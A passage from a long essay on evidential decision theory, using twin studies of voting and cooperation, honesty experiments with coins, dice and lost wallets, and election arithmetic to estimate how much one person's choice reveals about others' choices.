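A person's own choice improves her predictions most when she is judging people like herself and has little other reliable information. It misleads her when she is unusual, or when she lets it outweigh better evidence. But people don't seem to know when they are unusual. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, students whose answers were typical of the public projected no more than students whose answers were not (correlation 0.003).

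Trying to ignore one's own preferences does not reliably reduce projection either. Research on marketers, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*, found that trying to set aside their own preferences made them project less onto consumers if those preferences were clear and firmly held, but more if they were unsure what they liked.

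People may also project what they were tempted to do instead of what they did. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, asked 77 students to imagine choosing one of three objects, such as two green apples and a red one, before a stranger chose. Taking the red apple would leave the stranger no choice of colour. The students took the unique object 59 per cent of the time but predicted that others would take it 64 per cent of the time. If they had all predicted that others would choose as they did, the two figures would have matched. A second study linked this pessimism to the students' own selfish impulses, including those they had resisted.

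## Twin studies of voting, cooperation and dishonesty

Lewis suggested that a prisoner can treat the prisoner in the next cell as a rough replica of himself. An identical twin would be a much closer replica. Identical twins have the same genes, and most also grow up in the same home and go to the same school. If likeness alone ever makes one person's choice strong evidence of another's, it should do so for identical twins.

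### Separating genes from upbringing

Fraternal twins grow from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Like identical twins, they are the same age and have the same parents. If identical twins are more alike in some habit than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra likeness must come from genes.

The usual model divides the differences between people into three parts. One part comes from genes. Another comes from the shared environment, which covers everything that makes two children of one family alike, such as their parents' example. The rest comes from individual experience, such as an illness or a friend that only one twin had. The model then predicts how closely twins will correlate:

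identical twins' correlation = genes + shared environment

fraternal twins' correlation = ½ × genes + shared environment

Solving these equations gives:

genes = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × fraternal − identical

individual experience = 1 − identical

In the best-known study of twins and turnout, the correlation was 0.71 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins. Genes therefore account for 42 per cent of the differences in turnout, and shared environment and individual experience for 29 per cent each. Researchers call the genetic share heritability. It describes differences within a population, not how much genes contribute to any one person's decision to vote.

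### Turnout in Los Angeles

Those correlations come from *Genetic Variation in Political Participation*, by Fowler, Baker and Dawes (2008). (This is the political scientist Christopher Dawes, not Robyn Dawes, who defended projection.) The researchers matched a registry of same-sex twins to Los Angeles County's official records of who voted in eight elections from 2000 to 2005. They found 396 registered twins, including both twins in 84 identical pairs and 51 fraternal pairs.

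Fowler and his colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a single hidden propensity to vote underlies all eight of a person's decisions. In this model, genes accounted for 53 per cent of the differences in that propensity, shared environment for 35 per cent and individual experience for 12 per cent. With so few pairs, the data show how alike twins are much more clearly than why, and the genetic share could plausibly lie anywhere from 10 to 89 per cent. A version without shared environment fitted slightly better and gave a genetic share of 86 per cent.

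C depends only on how alike they are. Let p be the turnout in an election. If the twins decided independently, they would make different choices in a share 2 × p(1 − p) of pairs, and a correlation between them reduces that share by the fraction C. So:

C = 1 − (share of pairs who differ) ÷ (2 × p(1 − p))

Fowler and colleagues published turnout for each of the eight elections and the average number in which only one twin in a pair voted. These figures are enough to estimate C across all eight, and the last two rows below are calculated from them.

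| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, out of eight, in which the twins differed | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Number expected if they decided independently | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Average turnout among the identical twins was 57 per cent. In an election with that turnout, someone who knows only that one twin voted should put the chance that the other voted at about 82 per cent, or about 24 per cent if the first did not vote. If twins' decisions to pass on the money in the $10 game were as closely correlated as their decisions to vote, identical twins would be just above the threshold of 0.5 and fraternal twins would be below it.

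### Why the published correlations are not C

The correlations of 0.71 and 0.50 are higher than these values of C because they measure how closely the twins' inclinations to act are correlated, which C does not. Twin researchers usually assume that a yes-or-no act depends on a hidden, continuous inclination, and that a person acts when the inclination passes some threshold. The estimated correlation between the twins' inclinations is called a tetrachoric correlation.

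Two people with similar inclinations can still land on opposite sides of the threshold, so their acts correlate less than their inclinations do. If half the population acts and the inclinations follow a bell curve, the conversion is:

C = (2/π) × arcsin(tetrachoric correlation)

A tetrachoric correlation of 0.50 gives a C of 0.33. For uncommon acts such as fraud, the same correlation gives a lower C, about 0.25 when only one person in ten commits the act.

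For the Los Angeles figures, the formula gives a C of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.33 for fraternal twins, somewhat below the values in the table. The results may differ because the turnout rates include twins whose brother or sister the researchers couldn't find. With 135 pairs, we can't estimate C much more precisely than about 0.5 to 0.6 for identical twins and 0.3 to 0.45 for fraternal twins.

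### Larger samples of voters

Fowler and his colleagues repeated the analysis with 806 same-sex twins from a national study of young Americans, who reported whether they had voted in the last presidential election. Genes accounted for 72 per cent of the differences in their propensity to vote, with a plausible range of 32 to 93 per cent. Self-reports are weaker evidence than official records. Barber and Holbein (2024), in *Correction*, compared two large American surveys with the national voter file and found that the surveys greatly overstated turnout in nearly every group. If identical twins are also alike in how readily they claim to have voted, their reports will match more often than their votes.

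A later study, *Do Psychological Traits Mediate the Relationship Between Genes and Political Participation?*, used a much larger sample of more than 2,300 Swedish same-sex twin pairs, about half of them identical, according to ScienceNordic. Its abstract links political participation to cognitive ability, extraversion and a sense of control over one's life. A shared genetic factor explained most of the relationship between these traits and participation.

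### Cooperation with a twin and with strangers

*Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) came closest to testing the philosophers' case. Twins aged 10 to 82, in 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, played a prisoner's dilemma against their own twin. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and kept cooperating for longer.

That doesn't mean their C was high. Twins who nearly always cooperate will match in most rounds by chance alone. The players also knew each other well and could respond to earlier rounds. An identical twin may cooperate because she cares about her sister (a high K) or because she expects her sister to cooperate, without treating her own choice as evidence of anything. Segal and Hershberger interpreted the result in evolutionary terms, as a matter of how people treat close relatives.

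Being alike doesn't always help twins get along. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* describes a game in which twins aged seven to nine pulled marbles out of an apparatus. When they had to take turns winning, fraternal twins competed more than identical twins, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, identical twins competed far more. The competition came from fights over which end of the apparatus to use, perhaps because both twins wanted the same one.

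*Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* gives better evidence that identical twins think alike. The study tested tacit coordination, meaning agreement without negotiation, in 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated children of the same age who grow up as siblings. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions both for themselves and while trying to agree with their sibling. Identical twins agreed more overall than either of the other groups. Hofstadter's superrational players would need roughly this ability to coordinate, but no child in the study had anything to gain by letting the other down.

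Games with strangers measure twins' shared dispositions more cleanly, because the twins have no special reason to be kind to their partners. David Cesarini and colleagues (2008) had twins in Sweden and the United States play the trust game. One player decides how much money to send to an anonymous partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. Genes accounted for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the differences in both decisions, and individual experience for well over half. By the formulas above, the identical twins' correlation must have been below one half. This correlation is the equivalent of C for sums of money, because it is the extra amount to expect from one twin for each extra dollar that the other sends.

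Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, also found relatively low heritability in how much twins said they would contribute to a group. Heritability was higher when the twins knew that other members had given a lot. Identical twins may therefore resemble each other mainly in how they respond to generosity, but a player in a one-shot dilemma must choose without knowing what the other player has done.

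Questionnaires about trust have produced conflicting results. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, estimated from over 7,000 British twins that trust in people generally was 57 per cent heritable. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a sample of 1,012 people. A twin experiment, *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, found that genes partly explained trust, while shared upbringing explained distrust. Differences in the participants' ages and in the questions they were asked may explain some of the disagreement.

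The low figures in games may be partly due to variation in each person's own choices. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, participants played trust games in ten sessions over 20 days, and their behaviour was not stable. If a woman's choice is a poor guide to her own choice a few days later, it is unlikely to be a good guide to her twin's. Researchers can average out this variation to measure lasting dispositions, but a player trying to predict a single choice can't.

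### Attitudes to everyday dishonesty

Twin research on honesty has mostly studied what people approve of. Loewen, Dawes and colleagues (2013), in *The heritability of moral standards for everyday dishonesty*, found that genes accounted for much of the variation in how acceptable Swedish adult twins thought dishonest acts were. HRD's *Sorry I can't work today*, a trade press report, gives the details. The 2,273 participants judged four acts: claiming sick benefits while healthy, dodging fares on public transport, evading taxes and taking bribes at work. The heritability of these judgements was 42.5 per cent for claiming sick benefits and 26 per cent for evading taxes.

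Since the identical twins' correlation is the sum of the contributions of genes and shared environment, it should have been at least 0.425 for the first question and 0.26 for the second. But these are correlations between opinions. Two sisters may agree that fare-dodging is wrong while only one of them does it, perhaps because only one takes the bus. Estimating C for honest behaviour would require records of what both twins did, like the voting records in Los Angeles.

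A 2025 study of Australian twins found a similar pattern in moral outlook more broadly. PsyPost reports that impartial concern for everyone's welfare was 58 per cent heritable, and that growing up in the same household made little difference.

### Contact, surroundings and habit

About half of the Los Angeles twins lived at the same address as their twin (47 per cent of identical twins and 52 per cent of fraternal twins). Nickerson's canvassing experiments showed that one member of a household can bring another to the polls, so some of the twins' C probably comes from one twin influencing the other. Fowler and colleagues point out that identical twins were no more likely than fraternal twins to live together. Contact therefore probably doesn't explain why identical twins were more alike, though it may well have raised C for both.

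A more familiar dispute concerns the equal-environments assumption, which Felson (2013) defines as the assumption that more similar surroundings don't make twins more similar. Critics think that identical twins are closer and influence each other more than fraternal twins do. In reply, Fowler and colleagues cite research on twins who grew up apart and on twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. The usual pattern held in both cases. They also checked that their identical and fraternal twins had similar average education, house values and turnout. This last check is weak, because the two groups of families can be equally rich on average even if the identical twins have more friends in common.

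Researchers can also test for genetic influence using DNA, without comparing the two kinds of twins. In *A polygenic score for educational attainment partially predicts voter turnout*, Dawes, Okbay and colleagues found, using three American samples and one Swedish one, that genetic variants associated with staying longer in education also partly predict voting. Genes therefore probably play some part, but this doesn't tell us whether the twin studies have the right percentages. If those studies overstate the role of genes, C for twins stays the same, but more of it comes from surroundings, which strangers can share.

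These figures are hard to apply to a person who is still deciding, mainly because most people vote, or don't, out of habit. Suppose that in 40 per cent of identical pairs both twins always vote, and in another 40 per cent neither ever does. In the remaining 20 per cent, each twin decides at the last minute, independently of the other, and is equally likely to vote or not. The twins then differ in only 10 per cent of all pairs, so C is 0.8. Yet an undecided twin learns nothing from her choice about what her sister will do, and the twins who act out of habit already knew what they would do.

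The traits in the Swedish study make this worry more serious. By the time a woman is old enough to vote, she has a fair idea of how sociable she is and how much control she feels she has over her life. If genes affect turnout through traits like these, she can already infer from them much of what she could learn from her vote. Her vote could still be informative if twins also weigh decisions they find hard in similar ways, but none of the turnout studies measures that separately.

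### From twins to strangers

Two unrelated people from the same country are no more alike genetically than any two citizens, so the genetic part of the twins' resemblance doesn't apply to them. In the worked example, that leaves a correlation of 0.29 from shared environment, which corresponds to a C of about 0.19. That figure is for unrelated people who grew up in the same home. Strangers of the same class or town share less of their upbringing, so their C should be lower. If the model without any shared environment is right, 0.19 is too high even for people raised together.

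Turnout gaps between groups provide a more direct estimate. Suppose that a population consists of two groups of equal size, that overall turnout is 50 per cent, and that turnout in one group is higher than in the other by a fraction D. For two strangers from the same group, seen by someone who doesn't know which group it is:

C = D²

A gap of 10 percentage points gives a C of 0.01, and a gap of 30 points gives 0.09. To match the fraternal twins' 0.44, 83 per cent of one group would have to vote and 17 per cent of the other. *400 million voting records show profound racial and geographic disparities*, the study that Barber and Holbein corrected, found large gaps by age, race and party in the American elections of 2014 and 2016, but even a large gap gives a small C because the gap is squared.

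C is higher for people who share many characteristics. Fowler and colleagues mention a prominent model that uses 32 variables and accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in turnout. Two strangers alike in all 32 respects would have a C of about 0.31, which is lower than the C for fraternal twins in the table. C would be lower still for a voter who already knew how often such people vote.

These figures exclude influences that affect all voters at once. They compare each pair with average turnout in the same election, so if a dull campaign keeps a tenth of all voters at home, that effect isn't counted in C. But a voter doesn't know the average when she decides, and her uncertainty about it can link her choice to the choices of people who share only the election with her.

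## Honesty experiments and what one honest act reveals about others

Researchers could compare one twin's turnout with the other's because official records show who voted. There is usually no such record of honesty, because the best tests of it are acts that nobody else sees. Experimenters therefore give many people a chance to lie undetected and count how many claim to have been lucky.

### Counting lies that nobody saw

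The simplest version uses a coin. Hugh-Jones (2016), in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*, asked 1,390 people online to toss a coin and offered them $3 or $5 if they reported heads. About 695 would have reported heads if everyone had told the truth, but 947 did. The extra 252 had presumably tossed tails and lied. Someone willing to lie is just as likely to toss heads and not need to, so there were probably another 252 such people among those who reported heads truthfully. That makes 504 people, or 36 per cent, who would lie for the money. If h is the share who report heads:

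share willing to lie = 2 × h − 1

The method assumes that nobody who tosses heads reports tails. If so, everyone who reported tails was honest, and about 53 per cent of those who reported heads were willing to lie. The method also needs large groups. Hugh-Jones had about 90 people per country, so few that chance alone can move the estimate by 20 points either way.

A die leaves room for smaller lies. In a task that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced, people roll a die under a cup and earn the number they report in units of money, except that a six earns nothing. Gächter and Schulz, in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), gave this task to 2,568 students in 23 countries. The students rolled twice but had to report only the first roll. Hardly anyone would falsely claim a six, and only one honest person in six rolls one, so:

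share who are fully honest = 6 × share reporting six

People who lie as much as possible all report a five, though a sixth of them really roll it:

share who lie as much as possible = 6/5 × (share reporting five − 1/6)

On average across the countries, about 8 per cent of students reported a six and 30 per cent a five. About 49 per cent were therefore fully honest, and 16 per cent lied as much as they could. The other third or so were partly dishonest. Many of them may have reported the better of their two rolls, which would let them feel they hadn't made up a number.

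### How honest people are on average

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made little difference, and people who reported many times did not lie more as they gained experience.

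The three economists then ran new experiments to find out why. In one, they raised the chance of drawing the better-paid result from 10 to 60 per cent, and the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A simple dislike of lying can't explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases. But claiming the better-paid result looks less suspicious when more people draw it. Only two of the theories they considered passed all their tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

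Unlike the players in these games, the people tested in *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) didn't know they were in an experiment. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, they told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, left it and hurried out. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45.

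Employees contacted the owner for 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with $94.15. Security cameras and the presence of other people did not explain the pattern. Leaving out the key, which was useful only to the owner, lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, so some employees were evidently thinking of the owner. In separate surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

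### What one person's honesty says about a compatriot

The spread between countries gives an estimate of C for the honesty of two people from the same country. In Gächter and Schulz's experiment, countries' average claims had a standard deviation of 0.26 units, while individual claims had one of about 1.5 to 1.7. Most of the individual spread comes from the luck of the die, since even a perfectly honest group would have a standard deviation of 1.7, so comparing the two figures directly understates how much nationality matters.

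The estimated share of fully honest students is a better measure. It ranged from 4 to 87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Some of that spread is noise too, because each estimate comes from about 110 students and multiplies the few sixes they reported by six. Without the noise, the standard deviation is roughly 15 points. The earlier formula, C = s²/(p(1 − p)), then gives a C of about 0.09.

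The coin results need a similar correction, because half the honest people also reported heads, which hides much of the difference between countries. Nationality accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in Hugh-Jones's coin reports, after adjusting for chance differences between small samples. In Cohn and colleagues' wallet study, national rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. If national rates follow a bell curve, a range that wide among forty countries suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points.

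| Measure of honesty | Average share honest | Standard deviation between countries | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest about a die | 49% | 15 points | 0.09 |
| Unwilling to lie about a coin | 64% | 16 points | 0.11 |
| Reported a lost wallet | 46% | 14 points | 0.08 |

These rough figures agree fairly well. About nine tenths of the variation in honesty is between people in the same country. The coin figures imply that the chance of a person being honest is about 68 per cent if we learn that a compatriot is honest, and about 57 per cent if we learn that the compatriot is a liar.

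C isn't large even when the countries differ greatly. Suppose an observer knows that two employees come from the same country, and that it has either the highest wallet rate or the lowest, but she doesn't know which. Her C is 0.39, below the 0.5 that an evidential theorist needs in the $10 game.

How honest a country looks also depends on the test. Hugh-Jones gave the same people a music quiz and offered a reward for getting every answer right. Three of the questions, such as the year of Debussy's birth, were very hard to answer without looking them up, which participants had promised not to do. Japan had one of the highest rates of reported heads but the lowest quiz scores, which suggests little cheating on the quiz. Hugh-Jones suggests that the Japanese participants may have associated the coin toss with gambling, which is mostly illegal there. Across the fifteen countries, the correlation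 between the two measures was only 0.25, which could be due to chance with so few countries. One person's honesty about a coin toss may therefore be an even weaker guide to whether a compatriot cheats in a quiz.

Shared institutions are a plausible common cause of the differences that remain. Gächter and Schulz ranked countries by corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, at least eight years before their experiment, so the students could hardly have influenced the ranking. Students claimed an average of 3.17 units in countries with less rule-breaking and 3.53 in countries with more. Growing up around more rule-breaking seems to make people more willing to lie a little, but the share who lied as much as possible was unrelated to the ranking.

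### Whether honest people expect more honesty

Hugh-Jones also asked each participant to guess how many people in a hundred from a particular country had reported heads. Participants who had reported heads guessed about 4 higher than those who had reported tails. Guesses also rose by 2 for each hard quiz question the participant answered correctly. Less honest people therefore expected less honesty from others, much as the false consensus effect would predict.

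A gap of this size is not obviously a mistake. Nearly half the people who reported heads were honest people whose coin had landed heads, so the gap between liars and honest people was probably closer to 8. With a C of 0.11, a liar should expect 5 or 6 more reports of heads among a hundred compatriots than an honest person should. But participants projected just as much onto foreigners, even though their own choice told them less about foreigners than about compatriots.

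Their guesses were also unrelated to how often people in each country had actually reported heads, and fewer than one guess in four was within 10 points of the truth. Rewarding accuracy didn't help. On average, people expected their own country to be less honest than others, and people from more honest countries were more pessimistic about everyone. Hugh-Jones wonders whether news reports of dishonesty at home explain both results, but he could not test this.

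Such pessimism is common. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* that Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad combined 11 experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. About 30 per cent of participants cheated, but people overestimated the rate by 13.6 percentage points on average. Managers in a later study guessed 55 per cent. Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues, in *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*, also found that people in Turkey, Canada and South Africa tended to overestimate dishonesty.

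Honest people in the American experiments overestimated cheating too. If they had assumed that others would act as they did, they would have guessed too low. The researchers suggest that people may project the temptation they felt rather than what they did about it. Simão and Mata's students may have done the same when they expected others to be greedier with the apples.

Forecasts about the wallets were wrong in a different way. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict how many American employees would report each kind of wallet. The last column gives the actual rates for the United States, Britain and Poland combined.

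| Money in the wallet | Public's forecast | Economists' forecast | Actual rate, three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

Compared with these rates, both groups overestimated how many people would report an empty wallet, and the public underestimated how many would report a full one. Among the public, 64 per cent expected fewer reports when the wallet held more money, and only 18 per cent expected more. The economists did somewhat better, at 49 and 29 per cent.

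More projection might have improved these forecasts. People who imagined receiving the wallet themselves said that keeping a fuller one would feel more like stealing. The forecasters were thinking about other people and gave that feeling little weight. We can't be sure that they would have felt the same, because they were a different group. But most people in Hoch's study also projected too little.

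Some expectations were partly right. In the World Happiness Report (2025), the Nordic countries ranked highest for both expected and actual returns of lost wallets, although people generally underestimated how often wallets are returned. People may know roughly how their own country compares with others on a familiar matter like lost property, even if they are too pessimistic about it. They have much less reason to know how foreigners report coin tosses.

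Expectations could also affect honesty, with people telling the truth because they think others do. Abeler and colleagues tested this by asking participants to imagine different results from an experiment like the one they were in. This shifted their estimates of how others would report by more than 20 points but didn't change what they reported themselves. Honest people in such games therefore don't seem to behave like the conditional cooperators in earlier experiments, who give more when others do. Gächter and Schulz think people judge how much cheating is acceptable by what they see around them. The two findings are compatible if people are changed by years of living among cheats but not by reading one paragraph.

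### An honest habit and a single honest act

A long record is better evidence of a particular person's honesty than a single act. *Beyond attention* describes an experiment in which each person privately rolled a die 25 times, with an even chance of winning money on each roll. An honest person would report 20 or more wins only about once in 500 sessions. Someone who reports that many is probably lying, but a single reported win shows very little.

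A person's honesty in one setting also helps predict their honesty in another. An estimated 24 per cent of Hugh-Jones's participants who got none of the hard quiz questions right were willing to lie about the coin, compared with 54 per cent of those who got all three right. That 30-point difference is nearly three times as large as the difference that knowing one person's honesty about the coin makes to the estimate for a compatriot. People's stated views on right and wrong were a much worse guide. On a questionnaire where a score of 60 meant the strictest principles, those who reported heads averaged 50.9 and those who reported tails averaged 51.6.

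Some people also follow rules simply because they are rules. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes a task in which people sort balls into two buckets and are told to use the one that pays less. The rule is arbitrary and nobody enforces it, yet some participants obey it. Earlier research found that people who obey such a rule are also more likely to follow social norms in other dilemmas. Such people will probably return a wallet whatever it contains.

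But that person, like someone who has always returned excess change, learns little about others by doing it again. Someone who is tempted can learn more. Suppose a hotel receptionist is handed a wallet full of cash for the first time. She expects to keep it, but finds that she can't bring herself to and writes to the owner. She has discovered how strongly the thought of being a thief affects her, and many other people seem to react the same way, since adding money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. Her surprise is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a full wallet than about whether her compatriots are unusually honest. As with the tickle defence, she may get much of that evidence from a feeling before she acts.

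An honest act is weaker evidence of honesty when other people see it. In the experiments in *Honest Lies*, 95 per cent of participants were willing to pay to look honest, but only 44 per cent showed an intrinsic preference for being honest. Even if everyone with that preference was also willing to pay, seeing someone pay to look honest would raise the chance that they were intrinsically honest only from 44 to 46 per cent. People who had established an honest appearance then cheated as much as they could. The cashier will think well of the customer who returns the extra twenty dollars, and the customer may know better than the cashier how much that motivated him.

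## Elections: what one person's vote says about other votes

A receptionist who writes to the owner of a lost wallet knows she has helped somebody, but a voter in a national election can almost never point to anything her vote changed. If she votes to affect the result, either the tiny chance of deciding it must be reason enough, or the votes that tend to go along with hers must also matter.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

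Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, write the gain from voting as:

gain = d × B − c

Here d is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter would gain if her candidate won, and c is the cost of voting, minus any pleasure she takes in it. If each of two candidates is likely to get between 47 and 53 per cent of the vote, the margin could be as much as 6 per cent of the votes in either direction. If all margins in that 12-point range are equally likely, d is 1/(0.12 × n) in an election with n voters. With a million voters, that is 1 in 120,000. A voter who would be $10,000 better off if her candidate won can therefore expect to gain about 8 cents from voting, before subtracting c. As a rule of thumb for close elections, Edlin and colleagues use 10/n for d.

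A vote decides an American presidential election only if it breaks a tie in one state and that state settles the national result. Edlin and colleagues put the chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. The table gives estimates for particular elections, taken from Gelman's *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2008) for 2008, a blog post by Gelman (2016) for 2016, and Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) for 2024.

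| Election and state | Chance that one vote decides it |
|---|---|
| 2008, New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 10 million |
| 2008, average over the whole country | 1 in 60 million |
| 2016, New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 1 million |
| 2016, the safest states | about 1 in 1 billion, or less |
| 2024, Pennsylvania | 1 in 3 million |

The chance also depends on how much is known when someone estimates it. In the last week of the 2024 campaign, a reader of Neyman's post estimated the chance for Pennsylvania. He multiplied a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie there by a 35 per cent chance that the state would decide the election, and got 1 in 874,000. By then Neyman's estimate had risen to about 1 in a million.

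A result that close would probably go to court. But as Gelman points out, one vote can trigger a recount, so this hardly changes the estimate.

Even a small chance of deciding an election can justify voting on causal grounds alone, if the voter cares about other people. Suppose a voter thinks her candidate's victory would be worth $10 to each citizen, and a third of the population votes. In the election with margins of up to 6 per cent, her vote is worth about $250 in expected benefits to others. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because a larger population has more people to benefit but a proportionally smaller chance of a tie. If she values a dollar for someone else as much as ten cents for herself, she should vote as long as it costs her less than $25.

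This argument is much weaker in a safe state. If the benefit is $10 each for 330 million people and her vote has a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth $3.30 to everyone together, and she would value that at 33 cents. Gelman still recommends voting there, partly because a vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding who wins the national popular vote. But the popular vote doesn't choose the president, so deciding it would matter much less.

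### The evidential case

The political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed in 1991 that people vote because their own decision is evidence about their group's turnout. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, an anonymous summary, retells his analogy of a man who wants to intercept a colleague walking to work. The two have nearly identical tastes, so the man asks himself which route he would take from the colleague's house and waits along it. Similarly, a member of a political group can take her own readiness to vote as a sign of how many others in the group will vote, and the group is large enough to change the result. Grafstein showed mathematically that people who reason like this would turn out at roughly the rates seen in real elections.

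He returned to the subject in a later book chapter on Newcomb's problem. In the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, he calls voting the most notable of many political and social decisions with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Ahmed also argues briefly in his 2014 book that evidential theory can justify voting in a national election.

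The Wikisum author thinks the analogy fails when someone acts against inclination. If the man would naturally walk through the park but forces himself to take the main road, his colleague will still be in the park. Similarly, a woman who wants to stay at home but makes herself vote has no reason to think that others like her are doing the same. Grafstein had conceded that acting out of character "cannot be the agent's expected, rational behavior".

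This is the tickle defence again, with her wish to stay at home as the tickle. It is convincing for someone who knows what she wants and acts against it, but less so for someone who feels both dutiful and lazy and doesn't know which feeling she will act on. Her decision may be evidence of how other people with the same conflict are deciding that day.

In *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, Shevlin imagines that forecasters have identified one American whose decision to vote or stay at home predicts the winner 99 per cent of the time. They keep her name secret because a crowd of campaigners on her doorstep would ruin her value as a predictor. Shortly before the polls close on election day, she is still at home. She can't affect the result, because she lives in a safe state and most people have already voted. But if she doesn't vote, she can be almost certain that her party has lost. She eventually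 votes out of civic duty, without having decided which decision theory is right.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, argues that evidential theory gives voters in safe states a reason to vote when causal theory gives them almost none. In 2020, *The Economist* forecast that Joe Biden would win between 56 and 64 per cent of the vote in New Jersey, and gave him well over a 99 per cent chance of carrying the state. One more vote for him there would almost certainly not change the result. But a Democrat in New Jersey has a lot in common with Democrats in Pennsylvania, so her decision is evidence of theirs. The paper cites research showing that party loyalty and voting go together within demographic groups. It doesn't estimate how many other votes her decision is evidence of, though the argument depends on that number.

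### An example with ten million supporters

Suppose that two parties have 10 million supporters each. A woman who supports one of them expects 60 per cent of each side to vote, and her uncertainty about each figure, s, is 2 percentage points. The earlier formula gives the C between her and another supporter of her party:

C = 0.02² ÷ (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.0017

Multiplied by 10 million, this comes to about 17,000 more votes for her side if she votes than if she stays at home. If she votes, she should expect about 7,000 votes more than the original forecast of 6 million, and if she doesn't, about 10,000 fewer. Voting changes the forecast less because it was the more likely choice.

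About 12 million people will vote, so by Edlin and colleagues' rule each vote has a 1 in 1.2 million chance of deciding the election. An extra 17,000 votes would therefore raise her party's chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points.

But her vote may also be a sign that more of her opponents are voting. Let r be the correlation between turnout on the two sides. When both sides are the same size and equally hard to predict, she should expect r × 17,000 extra votes for the other side. If r is 0.7, that is about 12,000, which leaves her side a net gain of 5,000 votes and 0.4 percentage points.

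*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies to this objection that the two effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. That is true, but r could still be close to 1, depending on what makes her hesitate to vote. If it's the rain, her opponents have the same reason to stay at home. If it's her own party's dull candidate, they don't. In practice the two reasons mix, since she has to decide whether the candidate is worth going out in the rain for.

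Her vote can even be bad news for her side overall. Suppose that r is 0.8 and that her opponents' turnout is uncertain by 3 points, which is more than her own side's. She should then expect about 20,000 extra votes against her side and only 17,000 for it. An evidential theorist who cared only about the result would stay at home. The paper accepts this kind of conclusion for members of a minority whose abstention suggests that a larger number of their opponents will abstain.

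The same arithmetic applies to the voter in New Jersey. Suppose her party has 5 million supporters in Pennsylvania, and their turnout has a correlation of 0.5 with turnout among its supporters in New Jersey. Using the same C, her vote is evidence of about 4,000 extra votes in Pennsylvania. If each of those has a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election, her party's chance of winning is about 0.14 percentage points higher. Subtracting 70 per cent for her opponents leaves 0.04 points, or about 1 in 2,400. That is hundreds of thousands of times the 1 in a billion chance that her own ballot decides the election. The two theories therefore differ greatly for a voter in a safe state, even if these invented correlations are several times too high.

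### Voters who already know what they will do

So far the example has treated every supporter as equally likely to vote, but many people vote out of habit. Coppock and Green (2016) describe 15 experiments with campaigns aimed at minority voters in California, in which voting in one election raised the chance of voting in a later one by 23 percentage points. (A causal theorist can count that as well, since a vote today also brings her nearly a quarter of a vote in the future.)

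Suppose half of the 10 million supporters always vote, 30 per cent never do, and the remaining 20 per cent are waverers, who are equally likely to vote or not. Expected turnout is still 60 per cent. But if only the waverers' behaviour can change, their turnout has to vary by 10 percentage points for the total to vary by 2.

| What she knows about herself | Expected extra votes for her side | After subtracting 70% for opponents |
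|---|---|---|
| She always votes | 0 | 0 |
| She supports the party, but doesn't know her type | about 17,000 | about 5,000 |
| She is a waverer | about 80,000 | about 24,000 |

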